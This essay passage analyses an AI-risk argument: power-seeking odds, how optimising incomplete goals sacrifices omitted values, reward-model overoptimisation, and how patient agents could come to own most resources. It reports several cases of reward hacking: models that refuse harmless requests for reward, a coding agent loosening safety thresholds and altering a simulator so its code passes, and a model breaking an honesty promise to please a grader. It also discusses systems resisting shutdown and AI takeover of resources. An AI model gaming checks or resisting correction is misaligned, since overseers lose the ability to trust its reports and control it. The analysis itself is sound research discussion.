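Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent would be to seek power when it might fail and pay a high price. A simple calculation combines his two kinds of agent with the discount factor. Suppose that ordinary life among other agents resembles the boost, so that each step is worth 0.25 to the hard-to-please agent and about 0.92 to the easily pleased one. An attempt to gain near-total control takes 100 steps, during which the agent earns nothing. Afterwards, it earns 0.99 per step for ever if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If *v* is the value of a step of ordinary life and *q* the chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile when

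$$0.99\; q\, \gamma^{100} > v$$

The table gives the chance of success that each agent would need.

| Discount factor | Hard-to-please agent | Easily pleased agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| 0.99 | 69% | No chance is high enough |
| 0.999 | 28% | No chance is high enough |
| 0.9999 | 26% | 94% |

An impatient agent doesn't try, because the benefits come too late. A patient agent that is already satisfied with ordinary life tries only if it is almost certain to win. The danger comes from agents that are both patient and hard to satisfy, and an unbounded goal makes an agent very hard to satisfy. An honest factory's output is almost nothing compared with all the paperclips that the universe's resources could provide. If ordinary life is worth only a millionth as much as all those paperclips, even the impatient agent with γ = 0.9 would try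 if its chance of success were above 4 per cent.

These figures don't include any penalty for failure beyond the loss of future rewards, or any dislike of the means. They also depend on near-total control being possible. Tarsney notes that even the most powerful individuals today can't hope for anything close to it.

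## What strong optimisation does to things the goal leaves out

Step 3 is the claim that agents with unbounded goals sacrifice whatever those goals omit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known statement of this claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

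The variables affect each other because they compete for the same resources. Suppose a factory manager's bonus depends only on output. Each cut to spending on smoke filters pays for a little more production and carries no penalty, so the manager keeps cutting until no filters are left, even without any wish to pollute.

### Two goods and one budget

Suppose people divide a budget of 100 between *x*, which they can measure, and *y*, which they can't. Both matter to them, and the true value of a split is

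$$V = \ln x + \ln y$$

The logarithms mean that an extra unit of either good is worth less the more of it people already have. An optimiser whose only goal is *x* moves down this table:

| *x* (measured) | *y* (not measured) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

Raising *x* from 50 to 90 lowers the true value by 1, while raising it from 99 to 99.99 lowers the true value by 4.6, so most of the damage comes from the last small gains in *x*. An agent whose goal was met at 90 would do limited harm, but one with an unbounded goal keeps increasing *x*, and the true value falls without limit as *y* approaches zero.

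The same optimiser can do good at first. If it starts from 10 units of *x* and 90 of *y*, a split worth 6.8, it passes through the best possible split before it reaches the worst. Anyone who checked the results only up to the best split would conclude that *x* was an excellent measure of what people want.

### When an incomplete goal must do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this. They describe the world by a list of attributes, and people want more of each. A robot's goal covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

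Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its goal includes. This would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

People may still be better off than when the robot started, so the second theorem gives a condition under which they lose. For every level of value, the set of states that are physically feasible and at least that good for people must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete goal eventually pushes people's value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute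 can fall low enough. If the set is not compact for some level, at least one incomplete goal escapes this result. The two-good example meets the condition, which tends to hold when each attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, the more of it there is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they measure only the first two. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 each and the two measured quantities at 1 each, for a total value of 16. Shifting resources towards the measured quantities raises the total at first, and it reaches 20 when all four are at 5. If the shift continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the total drops to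 about 14.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because lower bounds may protect people. If a law kept *y* at 20 or more in the budget example, the optimiser would stop at 80 and 20, a split worth 7.4, which is better than the 6.8 it might have started from. It is too strong because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and an incomplete goal can do harm in those cases too.

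Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Given this condition, the first theorem is enough to show that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off. This argument requires only a ranking of worlds, without numbers for how good they are. Actual Balance is easy to believe if the omitted feature is the number of people alive. It is much less plausible for the number of cheeses in the shops, since a world with only one cheese could still be better than ours.

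Both theorems describe where optimisation ends, but not how quickly it gets there. They therefore suit an argument about the long run, but can't be used to estimate how long a flawed goal will remain useful.

### The loss depends on a real trade-off

In another of Neth's examples, true value is *x* + 2*y*, the budget limits *x* + *y* to 5, and the goal counts only *y*. Spending the whole budget on *y* maximises both the goal and true value, so omitting *x* from the goal does no harm.

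A more common reason for harmony is that the omitted good helps to produce the measured one. A firm that cares only about output will still pay for a canteen if well-fed workers produce more, but it has no reason to do so once machines do the work. Unused resources also reduce the conflict, because *x* can grow for a while without taking anything from *y*, but an optimiser with an unbounded goal eventually finds a use for them.

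Two essays question Russell's claim. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that omitted variables go to extremes only if the agent knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does. Ignorance does give an agent a reason for caution, since one that isn't sure whether bees matter for its crops should keep some bees. But it has no such reason to preserve something it knows is useless for its goal, even if it is unsure whether people value it. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that Russell's claim is less obvious when the variables in the goal need only reach ordinary, plausible values. That is a fair point about bounded goals, although, as noted earlier, an agent may still go to extremes to be more certain of meeting them.

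### Freezing what the goal omits, or revising the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. The first is to have the robot hold every attribute the goal omits at its present level. Suppose people have 30 units of *x*, 40 of *y* and 30 of the budget unspent. The robot can use only the unspent part, so it raises *x* to 60 and leaves *y* at 40, which increases the true value from 7.1 to 7.8. Every gain in the robot's score is then a real gain for people, as long as the goal treats the attributes it includes correctly. However, it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

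The second remedy is for people to keep changing the goal. This isn't enough by itself, because a robot might destroy a great deal of *y* for a tiny gain in *x* before anyone could react. The only safe policy with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as far as it needs to and puts everything it frees into the attributes its goal includes.

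With an efficient robot, people can make steady progress by setting the goal to whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it uses, and revising it before the world has changed much. If *x* is 90 and *y* is 10, another unit of *y* is worth nine times as much as another unit of *x*, so the goal should be *y*. The robot must work slowly enough for people to keep up. If people also freeze most attributes and let the robot trade the least pressing one for more of the most pressing one, the process eventually reaches the best feasible state.

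Neth objects that this requires people to know how much every attribute matters in every situation. People who could measure all that would hardly need a simplified goal. He suggests that people instead let the system run, switch it off when things start getting worse, and then look for a better goal. This requires them to know only whether life is improving. Even that can be hard to tell, because some harms appear late and a decline may have a cause other than the system, such as a natural disaster.

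Both versions assume that the system allows people to change its goal or switch it off. If step 2 is right, a capable system with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this. Russell's own proposal is meant to remove that reason. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that fixed objectives will become untenable because people cannot specify them completely and correctly, and proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective.

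### Goodhart's law and rare, large errors

The goals considered so far leave something out completely. A goal can also cover everything people want but measure it with some error. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose an answer's measured score *U* is the sum of its true quality *V* and an error *X*:

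$$U = V + X$$

Choosing the answers with the highest scores selects partly for quality and partly for scoring error. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 6 points above average has an expected quality only 3 points above average. The gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score, but choosing more strictly still produces better answers.

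The outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large errors are. Height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times as rich as average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a thin enough tail, stricter selection raises true quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, strict selection ends with answers no better than average.

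For example, suppose scores are accurate except that one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault that adds between 100 and 1,000 points. True quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring answer out of 100 will usually be free of the fault and about 2.5 points better than average. Out of 100,000 answers, about ten will trigger the fault, and the one with the largest error will score best. Its expected quality is close to average, so searching a thousand times as many answers removes nearly all the benefit.

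El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which form applies.

Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally 999,999 times in a million and once give an answer wrongly scored at a billion. It would average about 1,000 points per answer even though its behaviour had hardly changed.

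Kwa and colleagues found no sign of this in two openly available reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The distribution of scores looked thin-tailed in most tests. A search for extremely high scores found answers only about two points above normal, and these were extremely unlikely to occur naturally. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Capping the reward removes the tail, but if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, a capped agent will ignore the largest gains and losses.

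### Measured curves

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

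In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for the second method followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It would return to its starting level at *d* = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after testing values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula had log *d* in place of the second *d*.

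Larger proxies trained on more data gave higher peak scores. A larger GPT-3 model started with a higher score and gained less, but it exploited the proxy no more than a smaller one did. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings.

Independent, bell-shaped error can't explain the fall, because under that assumption the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors depend on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, the scores are exact for very good and very bad answers and noisy for mediocre ones. The errors are zero on average and have thin tails, yet the answers with the highest scores are mediocre.

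Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward rose while true performance fell, and some models learned to refuse harmless requests because refusing earned more reward. Performance fell less when the reward was better.

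Arunkumar V and Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a model had to give the reasons for decisions about who may access what, and a computer could calculate the true reward exactly. One flawed checker rewarded reasons that were sufficient for the decision, and the model learned to pad its answers. Its score from the checker ended at 0.94, while the true accuracy of its reasons fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

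How much optimisation a proxy can bear also depends on the feedback behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula for the best achievable gain. If *M* is the number of comparisons between answers in the training data and *K* is the limit on KL divergence, then roughly

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Once *K* is larger than log *M*, further optimisation has no more information to use, and developers risk over-optimising. More feedback helps, but very slowly. Doubling the gain requires raising *M* to the fourth power, such as from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. The formula fitted closely, though a plain logarithm did almost as well in several tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in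 the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last, which makes revising the goal a less promising remedy.

These experiments support the direction of the effect in step 3 more than its severity. The fall from 0.73 to 0.67 is much smaller than the collapse in the two-good example. The models were also producing text for a grader and could not take resources from anyone.

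### How much of human value a goal has to contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that human value is fragile: a goal could include nearly everything humans value and still lead to a worthless future. In his example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience.

Whether value is fragile in this way depends on how its parts combine. If the true value is ln *x* + ln *y*, no amount of *x* can make up for losing all of *y*. If it is √*x* + √*y*, moving from 50 of each to 100 of *x* and none of *y* only reduces it from 14.1 to 10. Yudkowsky's example of boredom supports his case well because variety affects how much everything else is worth, but many other things people value can probably substitute for one another.

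Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain to be safe for a very capable agent. They consider fixed goals that depend only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid with the goal of reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A less capable agent would be safer, because it could not get such changes to work.

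They prove a lower bound on the information required, which in simplified form is

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D(v \,\|\, a)$$

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. *D* measures the gap between *v*, the lowest acceptable result, and *a*, roughly what an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. The fraction 1/*p* is there because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the goal has to identify enough good outcomes that at least one is likely to be achievable.

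If *v* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the goal then needs about 2.3 billion bits, or less than 300 megabytes. Language models learn from far more text than that, although much of it carries no information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues' figure is prohibitive because they think that identifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that a goal might have to cover millions or billions of them.

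Their first theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to one in another. Marklund and colleagues reply that grouping similar outcomes may not help, because all the outcomes in a group may be unreachable in the same situation. This seems right for narrow groups, but a broad one such as "the lights stay on" can be achieved in nearly every situation. The theorem therefore gives strong reason to worry about goals that don't generalise, but much less reason to worry about goals learned from human writing.

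They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a goal with very little information about people's preferences can improve on the status quo if the agent optimises it gently enough. Quantilisers rely on a similar idea.

### Goals that include a little of everything

The two-good optimiser gives *y* no weight. Suppose its goal is instead ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y*, which gives *y* a tenth of the weight that people give it. It then chooses about 91 units of *x* and 9 of *y*, for a true value of 6.7. That is much closer to the best possible value, 7.8, than to the disaster at the bottom of the table. With a weight of only 0.01, it leaves about one unit of *y*, and the true value is 4.6.

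But a small weight helps only if *y* becomes more important to the agent as it gets scarcer. With the goal *x* + 0.1*y*, a unit of *x* is always worth ten times as much as a unit of *y*, so the agent leaves no *y*. With the goal *x* + 0.1 ln *y*, it leaves 0.1 units of *y*.

The difference grows with the agent's resources. If the budget rises from 100 to a million, the agent with the goal ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y* provides about 91,000 units of *y*, while the agent with the goal *x* + 0.1 ln *y* still provides only 0.1. A slight concern for people could therefore be worth a great deal to them, or almost nothing, depending on whether the agent values each additional unit of other things less as it gets more of them. The agent must also care about the right thing, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe.

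### Understanding a wish and acting on it

People no longer have to write a goal as a short list of variables, because language models can infer much of what a request leaves unsaid. A goal learned from human writing may therefore omit very little. On this view, Midas's wish went wrong because the god granting it did not understand what he meant.

*SpecBench* (2026) offers some support for this objection. It gives coding agents a specification and visible tests, then checks their programs with hidden tests of uses that the specification implies. Strong and weak models both scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. Scores were lower on the hidden tests, even for the strongest models, but the gap was smaller for stronger models, apparently because they were better at inferring what the program was for.

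Training can weaken the link between what a model understands and what it does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test of cheating in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The survey calls this suggestive evidence about one family of models. The extra training probably did not make R1-Zero worse at understanding what its users wanted. Højmark and colleagues describe another example, a late version of o3 that broke its own promise of honesty to please the grader.

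## How a lead in resources grows over time

An agent with an incomplete goal can do only as much damage as its resources allow. Step 4 is the claim that agents with unbounded goals will hold a growing share of the world's resources, even if they start with very little and never take anything by force.

### The share formula

Suppose a group of agents starts with a share *s* of all resources. Everyone else's resources grow at a rate *g* a year, and the group's grow faster by *d*. After *t* years the group has *s*·e<sup>(*g*+*d*)*t*</sup> and everyone else has (1 − *s*)·e<sup>*gt*</sup>. Dividing the group's resources by the total gives its share:

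$$\text{share}(t) = \frac{s\,e^{dt}}{1 - s + s\,e^{dt}}$$

The rate *g* cancels out, so only the gap in growth rates matters, not how fast the economy as a whole grows. If the group starts with 1 per cent of all resources and grows 3 percentage points faster, it holds half of them after about 153 years and 99 per cent after about 306. If it grows 30 points faster, it reaches those shares after about 15 and 31 years.

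Starting with few resources delays this less than one might expect. With a gap of 3 points, a group that starts with a millionth of all resources reaches half after about 461 years. The group that starts with 1 per cent, ten thousand times as much, takes about a third as long.

But a large share doesn't grow merely because it is large. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions the assumption that whoever has more control today will have an even greater share of it tomorrow. The formula supports her doubt, because a share of any size stays the same when everyone's resources grow at the same rate.

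Small gaps in growth rates can last a long time and add up to large differences in income. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* gives the example of Mali, where income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A gap of roughly 0.7 percentage points in annual growth is enough to produce that change.

### Patience and saving

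A gap in wealth can arise without conflict or any difference in skill if one agent saves more than another. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility, so every doubling of its spending is worth the same amount to it. It discounts future utility at a rate ρ a year (1 per cent means a yearly discount factor of about 0.99). If its investments return *r* a year, its best plan is to let its spending grow at *r* − ρ, because it then can't gain by moving a pound of spending from one year to another. If it spends a constant fraction *k* of its wealth each year, its wealth and spending both grow at *r* − *k*, so its best plan is to spend a fraction equal to its discount rate (*k* = ρ).

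For example, two agents each have £100 and earn 5 per cent on it. The one with a discount rate of 1 per cent spends £1 and reinvests £4, while the one with a rate of 4 per cent spends £4 and reinvests £1. The patient agent's wealth therefore grows 3 percentage points faster, the same gap as in the first example above.

Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, worked out a more general rule. If α measures how quickly extra spending loses its value, an agent living on its investments should save this fraction of its income:

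$$\frac{r - \rho}{\alpha\, r}$$

Logarithmic utility is the case α = 1. With a return of 5 per cent and a discount rate of 1 per cent, an agent with this utility saves 80 per cent of its income, and its wealth grows by 4 per cent a year. An equally patient agent with α = 2 saves 40 per cent, and its wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. So if two agents care equally about the future, the wealth of the one that is harder to satisfy grows faster.

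Ramsey ended his paper by conjecturing what would happen in a society of families that live forever and have different discount rates. Families whose discount rate is below the rate of interest keep saving until they reach "bliss", the highest utility anyone could have, which he assumed a finite income can buy. The others run down their wealth until they can barely survive. Society ends up with two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Unlike the thrifty families, who want no more once they reach bliss, an agent with a goal that is unbounded in amount has no level at which to stop.

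In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of the conjecture that doesn't assume bliss. In his model, households earn wages but can't borrow against future wages. In the long run, the interest rate settles at the discount rate of the most patient household, which by then owns all the capital. The others spend their wages as they earn them.

This result depends on its assumptions. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) assumes that people's impatience varies and that each owner takes the others' behaviour into account. In its model, everyone ends up owning some capital.

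### Accurate beliefs and bearable risks

Agents that save equally can still grow richer at different rates if they invest differently. In a 2006 paper, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which investors survive when they trade with one another for a very long time. They showed that, under certain conditions, the investor with the lowest sum of discount rate and error in its beliefs ends up with everything, whatever its attitude to risk. They measured the error by the KL divergence between the true odds and the odds the investor believes.

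Suppose investors bet once a year on a fair coin, and one thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance. This mistake has the same long-run effect as adding about 2 percentage points to that investor's discount rate. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, the mistaken investor therefore loses out to an accurate investor with a rate of 2 per cent but displaces one with a rate of 4 per cent.

The conditions are demanding, because people must be able to trade on every possible event and total resources must stay within fixed limits. If there are risks that nobody can trade, an investor with false beliefs may win, for instance because those beliefs lead it to save more. In an economy that grows without limit, attitudes to risk matter again.

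In earlier work, Blume and Easley (1992) took each investor's savings rate as given. Among investors who save at the same rate, the one that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth then does best in the long run. Trammell and Patel use the same principle, which they call the Kelly rule, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay on wealth after full automation. They write that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

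The Kelly rule calls for limited risks. If an investor repeatedly bets at even odds and wins 60 per cent of the time, the rule is to stake 20 per cent of their wealth each round, which makes it grow by about 2 per cent a round in the long run. Staking half would shrink it by about 3 per cent a round, even though each bet is favourable. The paperclip maximiser of the first section, which values every extra paperclip equally, would stake everything each time because that raises its expected wealth by 20 per cent a round, although it would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any wealth left after ten rounds.

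An unbounded goal doesn't by itself make an agent rich. An agent that values resources in proportion to their quantity will probably ruin itself unless it can spread its wealth over many independent bets, and a more cautious agent will take its place.

### What full automation would change

In Becker's model, people without capital still have their wages, which have historically made up 60 to 80 per cent of income in rich countries. Trammell and Patel argue that AI could remove this protection. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that the rich pull away from everyone else because they save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools added little without extra workers to use them, so returns fell and wages rose as capital accumulated. But if machines can do all the work, extra machines remain useful without extra workers, and nearly all income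 goes to whoever owns the machines.

The richest 1 per cent of Americans already own 54 per cent of households' public stock, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, partly because the fastest-growing companies often stay private, so small investors can't buy shares in them. Today, the fortunes of new founders displace old ones, but this would stop if the entrepreneurs were machines that somebody owned. Almost everything would eventually belong to people who were rich at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, and specifically to those who saved most and invested for long-run growth.

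Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 per cent. If machines don't replace workers perfectly, the share can reach 100 per cent only if capital grows without limit relative to labour. That requires the return on extra capital to stay always above what savers demand for waiting plus the cost of replacing old machines. Fast progress raises the replacement cost because it makes machines obsolete sooner. Graphics chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, according to a figure Trammell and Patel cite, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for ordinary equipment. If savers want 5 per cent for waiting, chips must return about 35 per cent a year, while ordinary equipment must return only 10 to 15. Albrecht thinks capital's share might therefore stop at 60 or 70 per cent.

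This objection is stronger against the claim that wages disappear than against the claim that patient owners end up with the capital. In Becker's steady state, capital has stopped accumulating, yet the most patient household still owns all of it. But if Albrecht is right, everyone else keeps a substantial income.

Another reason for doubt is that a few people have always wanted to accumulate without end, yet their families do not own the world. In a conversation that Patel hosted in 2026, the economist Alex Imas said that rich industrialists have tended to spend their money eventually, for example on libraries. Trammell answered that heirs and foundations had spent such fortunes before those fortunes could grow enough to take over the economy. Patel added that it was hard to invest in the economy as a whole before index funds existed.

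The arithmetic supports Trammell's explanation. If a family's wealth grows 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's for 30 years, its wealth relative to theirs rises by a factor of about 2.5. One heir who spends 60 per cent of the fortune erases that gain. An AI system need not die or leave its wealth to careless heirs. Trammell and Patel also suggest that committing an AI system to a fixed policy may be much easier than committing a person to one. These are the main reasons to think that step 4 could hold for AI systems even though it has failed for dynasties.

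### One country or company outgrowing the rest

The gap in growth could itself widen as an agent gets richer. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers an economy that can turn output into AI workers and robots, which then produce more output. In his illustration, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, and output follows

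$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - k\,Y_0\,t}$$

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose two countries that don't trade start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5 times, and the larger has 86 per cent of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent. In this model, unlike the previous one, a lead grows simply because it is a lead. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

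Trade weakens the result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with one another and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks that the leader in AI could reach this level, and that the United States and its allies together already have.

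Davidson finds imitation a more serious obstacle. Followers can copy inventions that cost the leader a lot to make, so the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling them abroad. AI would also be most useful when combined with factories and workers, most of which are in other countries. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

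A single company would start further behind. In Davidson's example, it has a monopoly on the most advanced AI and buys $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year immediately after AI matched human abilities, which would leave the company far behind when its rivals caught up. He later thought the company was more likely to succeed, because it might have much more capable AI by the time the race began, but he still thought it would probably fail.

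### Whether people would remain the owners

The argument so far does not require AI systems to own anything, since people could own the capital and have AI systems invest it for them. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget will eventually be able to buy equally good AI advice. If so, superior intelligence need not give AI systems a lasting advantage in investment returns.

People could also match a patient agent's saving. Someone who spends 4 per cent of their wealth a year could switch to 1 per cent. Their spending would drop to a quarter of what it was, but after about 46 years it would be higher than if they had never switched. People with nothing to invest can't do this, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or have more debts than assets.

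*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares future human owners of capital with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. New wealth came from factories and railways rather than farmland, and it was hard to know which ones to invest in. Shareholders also have little control over managers who know the business much better than they do. If the managers are AI systems, people could lose practical control while they still legally own everything.

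The essay adds that even a small transfer of wealth from people to AI systems, if repeated, erodes people's share. If 1 per cent of the wealth that people hold passes to AI systems in each economic generation, people's share halves after about 69 generations. If half passes in each generation, their share falls below 1 per cent after seven.

This calculation assumes that no wealth flows back to people. If people lose 1 per cent of their wealth to AI systems each year but recover 4 per cent of what the AI systems hold, through taxes or fees, the human share settles at 80 per cent. One commenter pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another argued that if AI systems reliably served their owners, most of the capital would stay with people, and compared this to a history in which aristocrats had a share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching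 them.

Much then depends on whether AI systems can own property. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel assume people will remain the main owners of capital. He argues that if AI systems may own capital, those told to seek the highest returns will end up with all of it. Grace notes that the earnings of AI systems currently go to their human owners, which puts the systems at a severe disadvantage in building up power.

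Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose, for the sake of safety, giving AI systems the rights to make contracts and hold property, as corporations can. They argue that current law will probably trap humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that AI systems with property would hesitate to seize anyone else's because their own might be taken next.

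Under these proposals, a system with its own property has more to lose from a rebellion, but it can also save, and so could eventually outgrow people peacefully. A rule that AI systems must spend or pay out a certain fraction of their wealth each year could keep much of the incentive not to rebel while preventing that growth.

### Taxes and force

Governments can also close a gap in growth by taxing it. Suppose a government takes a fraction τ of the fast-growing group's wealth each year and gives it to everyone else. If nobody changes their behaviour in response, the group's share settles at

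$$1 - \frac{\tau}{d}$$

If the gap in growth rates is 3 points before tax, a tax of 1 per cent limits the group to two-thirds of all wealth, and 2 per cent limits it to one-third. A tax of 3 per cent stops the group from growing faster than everyone else. If the gap is 30 points, a tax of 1 per cent still lets the group take 97 per cent of all wealth.

Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, but they expect investors to avoid it by moving their money. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor then puts all new investment into the other country, which will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a return of 5 per cent, or after a year at 100 per cent. A tax would therefore need international agreement. Albrecht adds that a tax on capital will also hurt workers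 as long as they still matter for production.

Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum rate of spending. If everyone had to spend at least 4 per cent of their wealth a year, the patient agent in the earlier example would lose its whole advantage. Mowshowitz doubts that a government could define "spending" well enough, and thinks such a rule would cause enormous waste.

Wealth also doesn't directly give a country control over people who can defend themselves. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and a thousand times the size of North Korea's. The United States can't dominate either country, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country with an overwhelming economic lead would probably also gain the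 technology to disable its rivals' weapons. That may be true eventually, but the lead would then matter because of the technology it provided, and rivals would have a reason to act before the lead was large enough to provide it.

Inside a country, the power to tax protects people only as long as they control the government. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. They acknowledge, though, that the rich might steer policy and that a state with a robotic army would not need popular support.

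### The comparison with corporations

Grace's most direct challenge is that the case for AI catastrophe seems to prove far too much if "AI systems" is replaced by "corporations". Corporations pursue goals, such as revenue, that differ from what people want overall. They can do things that no individual can, and they gather money and influence. By the same reasoning, they should already have taken control of the future. Corporations cause problems, but few people consider them a threat to humanity's existence.

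Grace anticipates the replies that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, and that corporations may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. She accepts that such differences could matter, but says the argument about AI must then mention them, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations.

Corporations can't grow without human workers, so part of what they produce goes to people as wages. They also pay profits to shareholders, who spend some of the money. New firms often take business from old ones, so companies rarely outgrow the economy (*d* > 0 in the share formula) for more than a few decades.

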